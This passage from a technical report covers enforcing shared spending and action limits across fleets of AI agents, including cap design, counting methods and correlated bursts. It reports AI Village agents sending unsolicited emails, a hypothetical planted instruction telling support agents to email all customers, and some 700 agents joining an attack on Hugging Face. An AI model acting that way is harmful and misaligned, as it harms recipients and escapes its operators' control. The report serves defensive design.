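By default, Redpanda gives each agent its own pool, so when one agent reaches its limit the others carry on. A default limit of 5 dollars a day therefore lets thirty agents spend a total of 150 dollars a day. Redpanda identifies agents by name, so the combined limit is the default multiplied by the number of registered names, and running copies that share a name should draw on the same pool.

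A spending cap labelled "organisation" may apply to each member separately rather than to their combined spending. In the gateway that Anthropic provides for companies to run themselves, an organisation-wide cap is a default that each developer inherits. Anthropic's example sets it at 500 dollars a month, which would allow a company with 200 developers to spend 100,000 dollars a month in total.

One faulty agent can use up a shared budget. Suppose the 30 support agents share 100 dollars a day and one gets stuck in a loop, making a 50-cent call every five seconds. It spends the whole budget in about 17 minutes, and the other 29 stop for the day.

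*Nested caps* combine the two arrangements by capping both each instance and the fleet as a whole. If each instance may spend at most 10 dollars a day, the looping agent stops after 10 dollars and leaves 90 for the rest. The table shows how the inner cap changes the result.

| Daily cap per instance | Sum of the 30 caps | Runaway instances needed to use up the fleet's $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $3,000 | 1 |
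| $20 | $600 | 5 |
| $10 | $300 | 10 |
| $5 | $150 | 20 |
| $3.33 | $99.90 | Impossible, even with all 30 |

In every row but the last, the inner caps add up to more than 100 dollars, so the company still needs the fleet's cap to enforce the total. The last row doesn't need the fleet's cap, but its equal shares stop a busy instance even when other instances have money left. A cap of 5 or 10 dollars lets a busy instance spend more than an equal share and keeps a few faulty instances from stopping the fleet.

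Nested caps can still cut off a team that is under its own limit. Snowflake describes an agent with a limit of 1,000 credits a month across all users and a limit of 500 for the finance team. If finance uses its 500 first, only finance loses access. If all the teams together reach 1,000 first, everyone loses access, even if finance has used only 100. The team limit caps finance's use but doesn't reserve any credits for it. To guarantee each team its full limit, the company would have to keep the sum of the team limits at or below the total limit.

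Caps also differ in which agents they stop, which matters as much as which actions they count. Redpanda's gateway rejects requests only from the agent that has reached its limit. In Docker, exhausting any budget ends the whole run. Separate named budgets can keep one Docker subagent from spending another's money, but if one subagent uses up its own budget, all the others stop too.

Snowflake enforces budgets more slowly than a gateway does. It checks spending periodically, then runs a procedure written by the customer, for example to withdraw a team's access. This can take up to eight hours after the team exceeds its budget, or up to two with a faster option. In eight hours, a team using 20 credits an hour could exceed a 500-credit budget by 160 credits. Snowflake therefore recommends setting an alert at 80 percent of the budget.

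### Dollars and tokens

Dollars are the easiest quantity to combine across agents, because the total doesn't depend on what each agent bought or in what order. Tokens can also be added up, but their total is a poor guide to cost because token prices differ. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, 100,000 tokens cost $0.50 if they are all input and $2.50 if they are all output.

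A dollar total requires a price for every action, and systems handle missing prices differently. Docker shows a warning when it can't price a model and adds nothing to the total for its use, so a fleet that switches to such a model could run indefinitely without reaching a dollar cap. Anthropic's self-hosted gateway charges an unknown model at the 5-dollar and 25-dollar rates above, and it estimates the cost of answers that the client cuts off early. For a limit that has to hold, a deliberately high guess is safer than zero. A separate token cap also helps because it doesn't depend on prices.

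### Messages, and a case from December 2025

A limit of 10,000 messages is ambiguous because it could count sends, deliveries or recipients. One email to 500 customers is one send but 500 deliveries, and ten emails to the same customer are ten deliveries to one recipient. Deliveries are normally the better unit for a fleet's total, because they can be summed across agents and an agent can't reduce its count by putting more addresses on each email. A second limit, per recipient, can prevent ten agents from emailing the same customer in one day. This limit also needs a shared count, since each agent may have written only once.

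The AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit project AI Digest, shows how quickly such messages accumulate. Its agents have their own computers, internet access and email accounts. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) records that on 22 December the organisers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. The agents also had to get confirmation that the recipients appreciated them. They sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus found complaints from the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, and the next day the organisers told the agents to stop.

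A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the project's narrative, which carries a warning that it may contain errors. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, independently checked one of the emails against the project's published transcripts. They show that Claude Opus found the address of Rob Pike, a designer of the Go programming language, in a public code repository and emailed him on 25 December. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email and probably should have done so sooner.

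The case also shows why the unit needs a definition. Claude Opus confirmed each email by checking that its own Sent folder had grown by one, from 58 to 59 in Pike's case. This per-agent count excluded emails sent by the other nine agents. The project's summary lists 157 "total acts" by Christmas Day, but it is unclear whose acts they were or whether each was an email. The summary doesn't give the exact number of emails sent by the whole group, which is the figure a fleet limit would have used.

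An earlier episode has the same problem. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents "attempted to send about 300 emails" to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Willison quotes the same sentence with the word "sent", and also quotes the project as saying that the agents had invented most of the addresses. Far fewer than 300 people must therefore have received an email. A limit on attempts would have stopped the agents earlier than a limit on deliveries, and it is simpler to enforce, because the mail server can count an attempt before it is clear whether the address exists.

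A daily limit of 25 emails per agent would have allowed both first-day totals, and 250 emails a day from the ten agents. A shared limit of 20 would have stopped them on the first day. But no limit above zero would have prevented every complaint, because a single unwanted email was enough to anger Pike. A numerical limit can contain the damage from bad messages, but it doesn't screen them individually. The project later adopted a stricter rule. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent must now get a person's approval of the recipient and the content before contacting someone, unless it is replying to a person who wrote first.

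Willison also points out that disabling the agents' email accounts wouldn't have been enough, because an agent with a web browser could register for a free account elsewhere. A count on the project's mail server would also miss messages sent from that account.

### Records that several agents read

A limit on record access can count either reads or distinct records. If two agents each read the same 1,000 customer records, they have made 2,000 reads but accessed only 1,000 distinct records. A company should count reads if it wants to limit the load on its database, and distinct records if it wants to limit how many people's data its agents have seen, since reading a record again doesn't expose anyone new.

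Let *A* and *B* be the sets of records that the two agents have read. The number of distinct records is the size of their *union*, the set of everything that is in either:

|*A* ∪ *B*| = |*A*| + |*B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*|.

The last term is the overlap, which can't be calculated from the two agents' totals. If each agent reports reading 1,000 records, the fleet may have read anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000 different records. The agents have to share which records they read, not just how many.

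A ledger can count distinct records exactly by keeping a set of their identifiers. Suppose the fleet may access at most 5,000 distinct records. When an agent asks to read a record whose identifier is already in the set, the ledger allows the read without counting it again. If the identifier is new and the set has fewer than 5,000 members, the ledger adds it and allows the read. Otherwise it refuses. The check and the addition must be one atomic step. When a search's results aren't known in advance, the ledger can reserve places for the maximum number of records the query can return, such as 50, and then release one place for each record already in the set.

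Leases still keep the fleet within a limit on distinct records, because the number of distinct records read across all regions is never more than the sum of the regions' counts. But they can waste much more of the limit. If five regions each have a lease of 1,000 and all read the same 1,000 records, every lease is exhausted when the fleet has used only 1,000 of its 5,000. The company can reduce this waste by always sending each customer's work to the same region.

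### Estimating distinct records with HyperLogLog

Exact sets grow with the number of records. At 16 bytes per identifier, 5,000 records take 80 kilobytes, which is trivial, but 100 million take 1.6 gigabytes. *HyperLogLog* is a method of estimating the number of distinct items from a small fixed amount of memory, called a *sketch*. It works as follows:

1. A hash function turns each identifier into a string of bits that looks random but is always the same for the same identifier.
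2. The first *p* bits select one of *m* = 2ᵖ small counters, called registers.
3. The program finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits. For 00001…, it is 5.
4. The register keeps the largest position it has received.

A position of 5 has a probability of 1 in 32, and a position of 20 about 1 in a million. A register that contains 20 is therefore a sign that many different identifiers have reached it. Reading the same record again changes nothing, because it produces the same bits. If *M*ᵢ is the value in register *i*, the basic estimate is

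*E* = *α* *m*² / (2^(−*M*₁) + 2^(−*M*₂) + … + 2^(−*M*ₘ)),

where *α* is a constant that corrects a systematic error. *LogLog-Beta and More* (2016) notes that this formula works poorly for small numbers of items and proposes a modified version for the whole range.

Sketches are easy to combine if every agent uses the same hash function and the same number of registers. The program takes the larger of the two values in each register, and the result is exactly the sketch of the union of the two sets of records. Two agents that read the same 1,000 records have identical sketches, so combining them leaves the estimate unchanged. Receiving the same report twice doesn't change it either. A company can also combine thirty daily sketches to estimate how many distinct records its fleet touched in a month, which it couldn't learn by adding up the daily totals.

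With *m* registers, the typical relative error, or standard error, is about 1.04 / √*m*. *Per-Flow Cardinality Estimation Based On Virtual LogLog Sketching* (2018) gives the example of 512 registers of 5 bits each, which take 320 bytes and have an error of about 5 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many registers. With 65,536 registers, the expected error is 0.41 percent, according to *HyperLogLog Sketch Acceleration on FPGA* (2020). In that paper's tests, the error stayed close to 1 percent with a 64-bit hash. With a 32-bit hash, it rose above 35 percent once there were more than 100 million distinct items, because too many of them had the same hash value.

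An error of this size matters little for an alert. If the company wants a warning at 4,000 records, the 320-byte sketch will typically trigger it within about 180 records of that number. The error matters more for a hard stop at 5,000. The estimate is about as likely to be low as high, so on roughly half the days when the fleet reaches the limit, it will pass 5,000 before the estimate does. If the estimate is 4.6 percent too low, the fleet will have read about 5,240 records by the time it is stopped. Repeating the estimate doesn't help, because the same records always produce the same error.

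The company could stop the fleet at an estimate of 4,310, three standard errors below the limit. This would leave almost 700 records of the allowance unused on a typical day, and an unusually large error could still let the fleet exceed 5,000. A sketch also can't show whether the fleet has already read a particular record, so it can't distinguish a repeat, which doesn't count toward the limit, from a new record that would exceed it. At 5,000 records, an exact set takes only 80 kilobytes and provides both an exact count and a way to check for repeats. Sketches are better suited to monitoring thousands of large totals at once, such as the number of distinct records each team's agents have touched this month. The company could keep exact sets for the few totals that must stop an agent.

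## How far a fleet can overshoot when its agents act alike

When a shared limit is enforced with an approximate count, agents can exceed it by as much as they spend before their reports arrive. If 1,000 agents share a limit and each makes an occasional 50-cent call, the unreported calls might cost 5 dollars or 500, depending on whether the agents act independently or all at once. *Correlated actions* are those that many agents take at about the same time for a common reason. Even weak correlation makes a large fleet's total much harder to predict.

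### The arithmetic of correlation

Call the time during which the count is out of date a window, and suppose that each of *N* agents acts at most once per window. Let *s* be the standard deviation of one agent's contribution to the total, and *ρ* the correlation between any two agents. If *ρ* is 0, they have no tendency to act together, and if it is 1, they always do the same thing. The variance of the total is the sum of *N* variances, each *s*², and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each *ρs*²:

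variance = *Ns*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρs*² = *Ns*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for the average of several yes-or-no answers from language models.

If an agent acts with probability *p*, its variance is *s*² = *p*(1 − *p*). For 1,000 agents that each act with probability 0.01, the fleet takes 10 actions per window on average at any correlation, but the spread around that average varies widely with the correlation.

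| Correlation between two agents | Standard deviation of the fleet's total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 99.5 |

In a fleet of 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.1 between agents raises the standard deviation tenfold. If one agent acts, the chance that a particular other agent acts in the same window is still only about 11 percent, compared with 1 percent if they are independent. The combined effect is large because the fleet has almost half a million pairs.

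Adding agents doesn't eliminate this variation when they act alike. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation is about 10 percent of the average if they are independent, but about 315 percent if their correlation *ρ* is 0.1. A fleet of *N* correlated agents has the same relative variation as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents. That number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is 10 in this case.

### Why ordinary traffic is a poor guide

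A total that averages 10, has a standard deviation of 32 and can't fall below zero must occasionally be very large. How large depends on the way the agents influence one another, which the correlation alone doesn't determine. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), which studies majority votes, uses a simple model in which all agents copy one choice with probability *ρ* and otherwise decide independently. With *ρ* = 0.1, a window can go three ways:

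- In 90 percent of windows, the agents decide independently and take about 10 actions.
- In 9.9 percent, they all copy a choice not to act.
- In 0.1 percent, they all copy a choice to act and take 1,000 actions.

A fleet with busy and quiet periods can have the same average, standard deviation and correlation. Suppose that in one window out of 20 each agent acts with probability 14.7 percent, and in the others 0.28 percent. The busy windows then have about 147 actions, and a window with 1,000 is practically impossible.

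A short test would probably miss the burst of 1,000. If a window lasts 30 seconds, an hour-long test covers 120 windows and has an 89 percent chance of containing no burst. Without a burst, the standard deviation would typically be about 4, so the company might conclude that its agents were nearly independent.

Bursts are also more likely to occur at the limit than their rarity suggests. In the copying model, only one window in 1,000 is a burst, but bursts account for a tenth of all actions. The fleet would therefore cross a large daily limit during a burst on about one day in ten. If the count becomes accurate only at the end of each window, and windows don't affect one another, the average overshoot is approximately

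(average + variance / average − 1) / 2.

This gives 5 calls ($2.50) for independent agents and 54 calls ($27) at a correlation of 0.1. The result is the same for both correlated fleets because their averages and variances are equal. But a burst in the copying model can exceed the limit by almost $500, while a typical busy window can exceed it by only about $75. The variance is therefore enough for an owner who can accept a small average loss, but a strict maximum has to allow for the largest burst.

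The correlation may also change from one minute to the next. It could be close to zero while agents work on unrelated tickets and close to one after a shared service fails, so a monthly average would be wrong for both situations.

### What makes agents act together

Five common causes can affect many agents at once:

- **The same model and prompt.** If a supplier changes a form, 30 support agents may all misread it in the same way and make the same unnecessary paid calls.
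- **A shared schedule.** In its documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic explains that if every task ran exactly on time, many sessions would call its service at the same moment. A daily limit can itself create such a schedule, because agents that stopped at the limit may all resume at midnight.
- **One error that makes every agent retry.** If a model provider is unavailable for five minutes, every waiting agent may try again as soon as it recovers. Jiang and colleagues include such retry storms among the overloads that Uber's limiter has prevented.
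- **One malicious text that many agents read.** An attacker might plant an instruction in a help article that every support agent consults, telling the agents to email all their customers.
- **Messages between agents.** One agent may recommend a paid data source to the others, which then all start using it.

Agents that share a model don't necessarily act in a burst. If the 30 support agents encounter the changed form at different times, their mistake raises the day's total, but the reports have time to arrive between calls. A shared schedule or a sudden failure is more dangerous when the count lags, because it also makes the agents act at the same time.

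### How similarly language models answer

Studies provide good evidence that language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

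Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those shared features. A company that runs several good models can't assume they fail independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

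*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the variance formula directly to the errors of nine models acting as judges. Their votes were equivalent to about two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

Most fleets run many copies of one model, and these copies can be even more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

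A company cannot use any of these figures directly as *ρ* in its own calculation. The researchers gave every model or copy the same question, while support agents usually work on different tickets. The studies also measured whether the answers matched, not whether the models acted within the same 30 seconds. Their results are most relevant when one input, such as the changed form or the malicious article, reaches the whole fleet, because many agents may then respond in the same way.

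A correlation measured in a small team may also not hold for a large fleet. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines teams of 2 to 30 agents that communicate, and models the correlation among *N* agents as *cN*^(−*β*), where *β* determines how quickly it falls as the team grows. Suppose 30 agents have a correlation of 0.1. If *β* is 0, the correlation is the same for 1,000 agents, and the standard deviation in the earlier example is 32. If *β* is 1, the correlation falls to 0.003 and the standard deviation to 6.

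### Experiments on herding

Agents that can see one another's choices may also start to copy them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using 13 models and 168,480 simulated agents. Each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose without seeing others' recommendations. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how often earlier agents in their group had recommended each song, and half of these groups also saw the most popular songs first.

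The counts changed every model's choices. On average, the models' choices were about nine times as far from the independent group's as people's were in an earlier experiment when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were in order of popularity. The first 30 agents often determined the result. When the popular songs came first, these agents' choices predicted later agents' choices better than the independent group's choices did, for all 13 models. Human groups moved back towards their independent preferences in 15 of 16 cases, but the models did this much less consistently.

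Models with higher scores on a general capability index were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human result. Hashemi and colleagues warn that the comparison with people is only approximate, because the human participants listened to songs and downloaded them. For a fleet's limit, it matters more that the agents acted one after another, so the experiment doesn't measure simultaneous bursts. It does show that agents can converge on one option, which could exhaust a limit on a particular tool or supplier.

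The evidence from other settings is mixed. In the simulated stock market of *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), agents saw how many others followed each trading style. Qwen agents set up to follow the crowd switched to the majority style earlier than other Qwen agents, but for some other models the effect was small and close to random.

Two experiments resemble a shared limit more closely because their agents competed for capacity. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents didn't know the capacity or how many other agents there were. Overload depended on how scarce the resource was and fell close to zero when it was plentiful. The models had at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than those in current commercial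 agents.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two servers that could accept only a limited number of jobs per round. Even with shared evidence that capacity had increased, the agents did not use all of it. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that such agents also need help spreading their demand. An accurate public count may therefore not be enough if every agent reacts to it the same way.

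Agents also act jointly outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can act jointly, but it did not test a cumulative limit.

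### Knight Capital's disconnected limit

Conventional software provides a clear example of identical actions exceeding a limit. On 1 August 2012, a program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an administrative order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

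Knight's program divided each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. A reused setting then activated old code on that server. The old code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved that count in 2005 without retesting the old code, so the server kept sending orders after a customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the program sending the smaller orders.

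The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected these trades, but hadn't connected the limit to any automatic control that could stop new orders. Employees watched a tool that showed positions only after trades had taken place. It sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

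The combined position grew to 6.65 billion dollars in 45 minutes, an average of about 2.5 million dollars per second. At that rate, it would have passed the 2-million-dollar limit in the first second. An automatic stop that took effect three seconds later would have let it reach about 9.4 million dollars, more than four times the limit but less than 0.2 percent of the actual position. Even a count that ran a few seconds late would therefore have prevented most of the damage if Knight had connected it to a control that stopped orders.

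In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made matters worse because new orders then activated the old code on those servers too. A company that responds to a faulty agent by changing the whole fleet's prompt or code takes a similar risk, because a mistake in the change would reach every instance.

### What the SEC requires of brokers

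Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. These brokers need automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset total (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010). They must set a total for each customer and one for their own trading.

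Brokers must count each order when they enter it, even if it hasn't yet led to a trade. The rule thus resembles a ledger that reserves money before an action. One commenter proposed counting only completed trades and blocking new orders once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC rejected this because financial exposure can accumulate very quickly in electronic markets.

A broker may divide a customer's total limit among exchanges, which works much like fixed leases. In the SEC's example, a customer with a limit of 1 million dollars trades on five exchanges, and the broker sets a limit of 200,000 dollars at each. The broker can't raise the limit at one exchange to make up for an unused amount at another. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), separate controls are acceptable only if the broker coordinates them.

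The rule also lets a broker count orders at less than their full value when a trading strategy places many orders but completes few, if a reasonable model supports the discount. This can understate exposure when many orders are completed together. Suppose 5 percent of a customer's orders usually lead to trades, so the broker counts $1 million of orders as $50,000. If a sudden price movement completes all of them, the customer's exposure is 20 times the recorded amount. The SEC requires brokers to monitor the accuracy of these models, but past averages may not include such a day.

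The broker sets the limit using its own reasonable judgement under the rule, and a working control can't compensate for a limit that is far too high. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists unreasonable limits on daily totals among the faults FINRA has found at firms.

### Keeping bursts small

A company can limit how many actions a common cause triggers before the reports arrive, even though it can't prevent every such cause. For 1,000 agents making 50-cent calls against a total that is 30 seconds out of date, the worst-case overshoot depends on how the company restricts their calls.

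| Restriction | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|
| Each agent starts at most one call every 5 seconds | $3,500 |
| Each agent starts at most one call a minute | $500 |
| The fleet has at most 100 calls running at once, each lasting at least 25 seconds | $100 |

A rate limit on each agent is simple because the agent can enforce it without exchanging messages. It works well when a few agents get stuck in a loop. But like faster reports, it can't stop all 1,000 agents from starting one call each at the same time, which costs 500 dollars in total.

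A *concurrency cap*, which limits how many calls can run at once, prevents that simultaneous start. If the cap is 100 and each call takes at least 25 seconds, at most 200 calls can start in 30 seconds. In the earlier example of 10 calls per window, only about eight calls run at once, so the cap would hardly affect ordinary work. If all 1,000 agents tried to make a call at once, the last call would finish after about four minutes, and most of the calls would still be waiting when the first reports arrived.

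The cap applies to the whole fleet but doesn't need a central count. Ten gateways can each allow 10 calls at once, although calls at a busy gateway may then have to wait while another gateway has free places. Each gateway must keep a place occupied until the provider finishes the call. If a gateway times out after 5 seconds and starts another call while the provider continues to work and bill, each place can start seven calls in 30 seconds, and the worst case rises from 100 dollars to 350. The fleet still needs the daily limit as well as the concurrency cap, because 100 places in constant use could spend 10,000 dollars in about 83 minutes.

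Staggering start times keeps agents on a shared schedule from all acting at once. Anthropic's desktop version of Claude Code gives each hourly task a fixed delay of up to 10 minutes. If a company spread 1,000 tasks evenly over that time, about 50 would start in any 30 seconds. Random delays would produce the same average but wouldn't cap the number. Retries need random delays too, because agents that fail together and then wait exactly 1, 2 and 4 seconds will keep retrying together. Staggering helps less when a malicious article or a message from another agent triggers the agents, because the company doesn't know in advance when they will react.

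Leases already keep the fleet within its limit, even if every agent acts at once. Making them smaller near the limit helps keep the remaining budget from being held in one place when a burst of calls needs it in another. But leases can be too small to use. If 200 dollars remain, dividing them among 1,000 agents gives each only 20 cents, too little for a 50-cent call. Giving 10 dollars to each of 20 gateways instead allows 20 calls at each, or 400 in total, so some agents will still have to stop.

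A company that switches from approximate to exact counting near the limit must switch early enough to absorb the largest burst. A margin of three standard deviations above the average would be about 10 dollars for independent agents and 52 dollars at a correlation of 0.1. Neither covers a burst of 1,000 calls, which costs 500 dollars. With the concurrency cap, the worst case falls from 3,500 dollars to 100, so a fleet with a 10,000-dollar limit could switch at 9,900 dollars instead of 6,500. If a burst triggers the switch, hundreds of agents may ask the ledger for permission at once.

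## What exact counting costs in time and capacity

A strict ledger makes every agent wait for each check, and companies with very heavy traffic have given up exact counting partly because of that delay. Whether an agent fleet has the same problem depends on how often its agents act and how long each check takes.

Each check takes time because the request has to travel to the ledger and back, and it may have to queue there behind other requests for the same total. If the ledger keeps copies elsewhere, it may have to update them before responding. The company also has to run and maintain the machines.

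### Delays at Uber and Databricks

Before Uber adopted its current limiter, many of its services called Redis over the network for every request. Jiang and colleagues show how response times changed at one large service when local decisions replaced its Redis limiter.

| Response time | Requests per second before | Requests per second after |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 ms | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| 3–4 ms | 50,000 | 170,000 |
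| 4–5 ms | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 5–6 ms | 80,000 | 34,000 |
| Over 6 ms | 100,000 | 20,000 |

The share of requests that took more than 6 milliseconds fell from 28 percent to 5 percent. The median fell from about 5 milliseconds to about 4, which fits the drop of around 1 millisecond that Jiang and colleagues report across Uber's key endpoints. The delay exceeded by only the slowest 0.5 percent of requests (the 99.5th percentile) fell far more, from several hundred milliseconds to tens. Because this was a migration rather than a controlled experiment, some of the gain may have come from replacing overloaded or badly tuned limiters.

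At Databricks, each check used to require two network trips, one to the limiter and one from the limiter to a single Redis instance. According to ByteByteGo, the 99th-percentile network delay between services at one cloud provider was 10 to 20 milliseconds. Databricks cut the longest delays about tenfold by letting clients decide without waiting.

A delay of 20 milliseconds is serious for a service that answers in 4, but most agent actions take much longer. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents' model calls, reports a median of 850 milliseconds for web and API tool calls in production traces, and 4.5 seconds at the 95th percentile. A model that produces 100 tokens per second needs 5 seconds for a 500-token answer. A 20-millisecond check adds 2.4 percent to the median tool call and 0.4 percent to the model call. Settlement needn't add delay, because the agent can continue while the ledger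 records the actual cost. Estimating a call's cost can take longer than checking the limit, as it did when Khan counted the tokens before each call.

### How many checks a fleet makes

If 1,000 agents each act once every five seconds, they make 200 checks per second. Uber's limiter handles 80 million requests per second, 400,000 times as many. Jiang and colleagues estimate that counting centrally in Redis would have required hundreds of clusters, but they were planning for hundreds of thousands of hosts.

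Measurements of agents suggest that 200 checks per second is a realistic figure even for a large service. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 4,641 benchmark requests with 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls, or about 39 actions per request. It also covers 178,799 production sessions from a single day, which would have needed about 80 checks per second on average if each had taken 39 actions. Production sessions may differ from the benchmarks, and the busiest minute could be several times the average, but the total would still be tiny compared with Uber's.

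One machine can do the arithmetic for far more checks than that. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) measured a ledger that checks each action against limits for the agent, its workflow and the customer that owns them. Reserving and confirming an amount took a median of 2.6 microseconds. When 32 threads shared one customer total, the ledger completed a few hundred thousand of these cycles per second. Each open reservation took 240 bytes.

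Those figures are for a ledger held in one machine's memory, with no saved record, copies or crash recovery. Mohammadi notes that a durable ledger must also write a log entry for every spend, and that one spread over several hosts needs coordination between them. Saving and copying the count therefore limit a real ledger long before the arithmetic does.

### Waiting for one busy record

A ledger has to process requests against the same total one at a time, since each decision depends on the previous one. If each operation locks the total for *h* seconds, the ledger can handle at most 1/*h* operations per second. With a reservation and a settlement for each action, 200 actions per second require 400 operations per second, so *h* has to be less than 2.5 milliseconds. If the database locks the total for 5 milliseconds while it saves each change and sends it to a second machine, it can handle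 only 200 operations per second, and the queue keeps growing.

Requests also have to wait when the ledger has capacity to spare. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly *h*, the average wait is

*h* × *u* / (2(1 − *u*)),

where *u* is the fraction of the time that the ledger is busy. With an *h* of 2 milliseconds and 400 operations per second, *u* is 0.8 and the average wait is 4 milliseconds. But the formula assumes that agents act independently. If all 1,000 ask at the same moment, the last one waits about two seconds. Under an approximate count, a burst like this causes overshoot. A strict ledger turns it into a queue.

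The ledger can shorten the queue by saving decisions in groups. It decides requests in memory, in order of arrival, and every 10 milliseconds it writes all the new decisions to the log at once. It answers the agents only after the write succeeds, so no agent acts on a hold that a crash could erase. At 400 operations per second, each write covers about four decisions. A burst of 1,000 requests fits into one or two writes, because deciding them in memory takes only a few milliseconds. When the ledger is idle, an agent waits slightly longer than it would if its decision were written immediately, but a slow disk no longer limits the ledger to one decision per write.

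### Recounting the past

Some exact limiters have been slow because they recounted old events at every check. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that many websites use for encrypted connections, stored each certificate as a database row and applied a weekly limit by finding and counting the matching rows. Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, says this became a bottleneck. At the time of the post, Let's Encrypt was issuing about 340,000 certificates an hour, or only 94 per second, although it also had to check failed requests and apply several limits.

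The replacement stores a single timestamp for each limit in Redis and updates it with simple arithmetic. Operations on the main database fell by 80 percent. When a new set of limits raised the number of timestamps from 12.6 million to more than 30 million within a week, Frank's team noticed no effect on response times.

ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* describes similar trouble with Redis. Recording the time of every request caused queues and timeouts, so the company switched to less precise counts for fixed intervals. Exact enforcement of a limit over any rolling 60-second period requires a record of request times, but a daily budget needs only one running total and a list of open reservations.

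### Splitting a busy counter

To *shard* data is to divide it among several machines. Rockset's *How We Improved the Concurrency and Scalability of Our Redis Rate Limiting* lists sharding among the remedies the database company considered for an overloaded limiter, along with batching requests and reserving larger blocks of tokens in advance. Each machine would keep the counts for some of the limits. This works well for a company with a million customers and a separate limit for each, but it doesn't help with a single fleet-wide total. Databricks had this problem with very popular keys, which overloaded one machine while others were idle.

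A company can split the total itself across several machines. Suppose it replaces the single counter for a 10,000-dollar limit with ten counters on ten machines, and each agent picks one at random for every call. Each machine then handles about a tenth of the updates. But to check the limit exactly, the system has to add up all ten counters, and other agents may change them while it does so. If it locks all ten during each check, it loses the extra capacity.

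Alternatively, each small counter can enforce its own limit of 1,000 dollars. Each check then needs only one machine, but the company has divided the limit into ten fixed leases. With 50-cent calls spread at random, the first counter typically fills up when the fleet has spent about 97 percent of the budget. Agents can then try the other counters, which adds requests near the limit. If agents choose their counter by region instead, uneven demand can leave much more of the budget unused when the first counter fills up. Splitting a counter therefore raises capacity, but the company again has to decide how to divide the budget and move unused parts between counters.

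### Copies in other places

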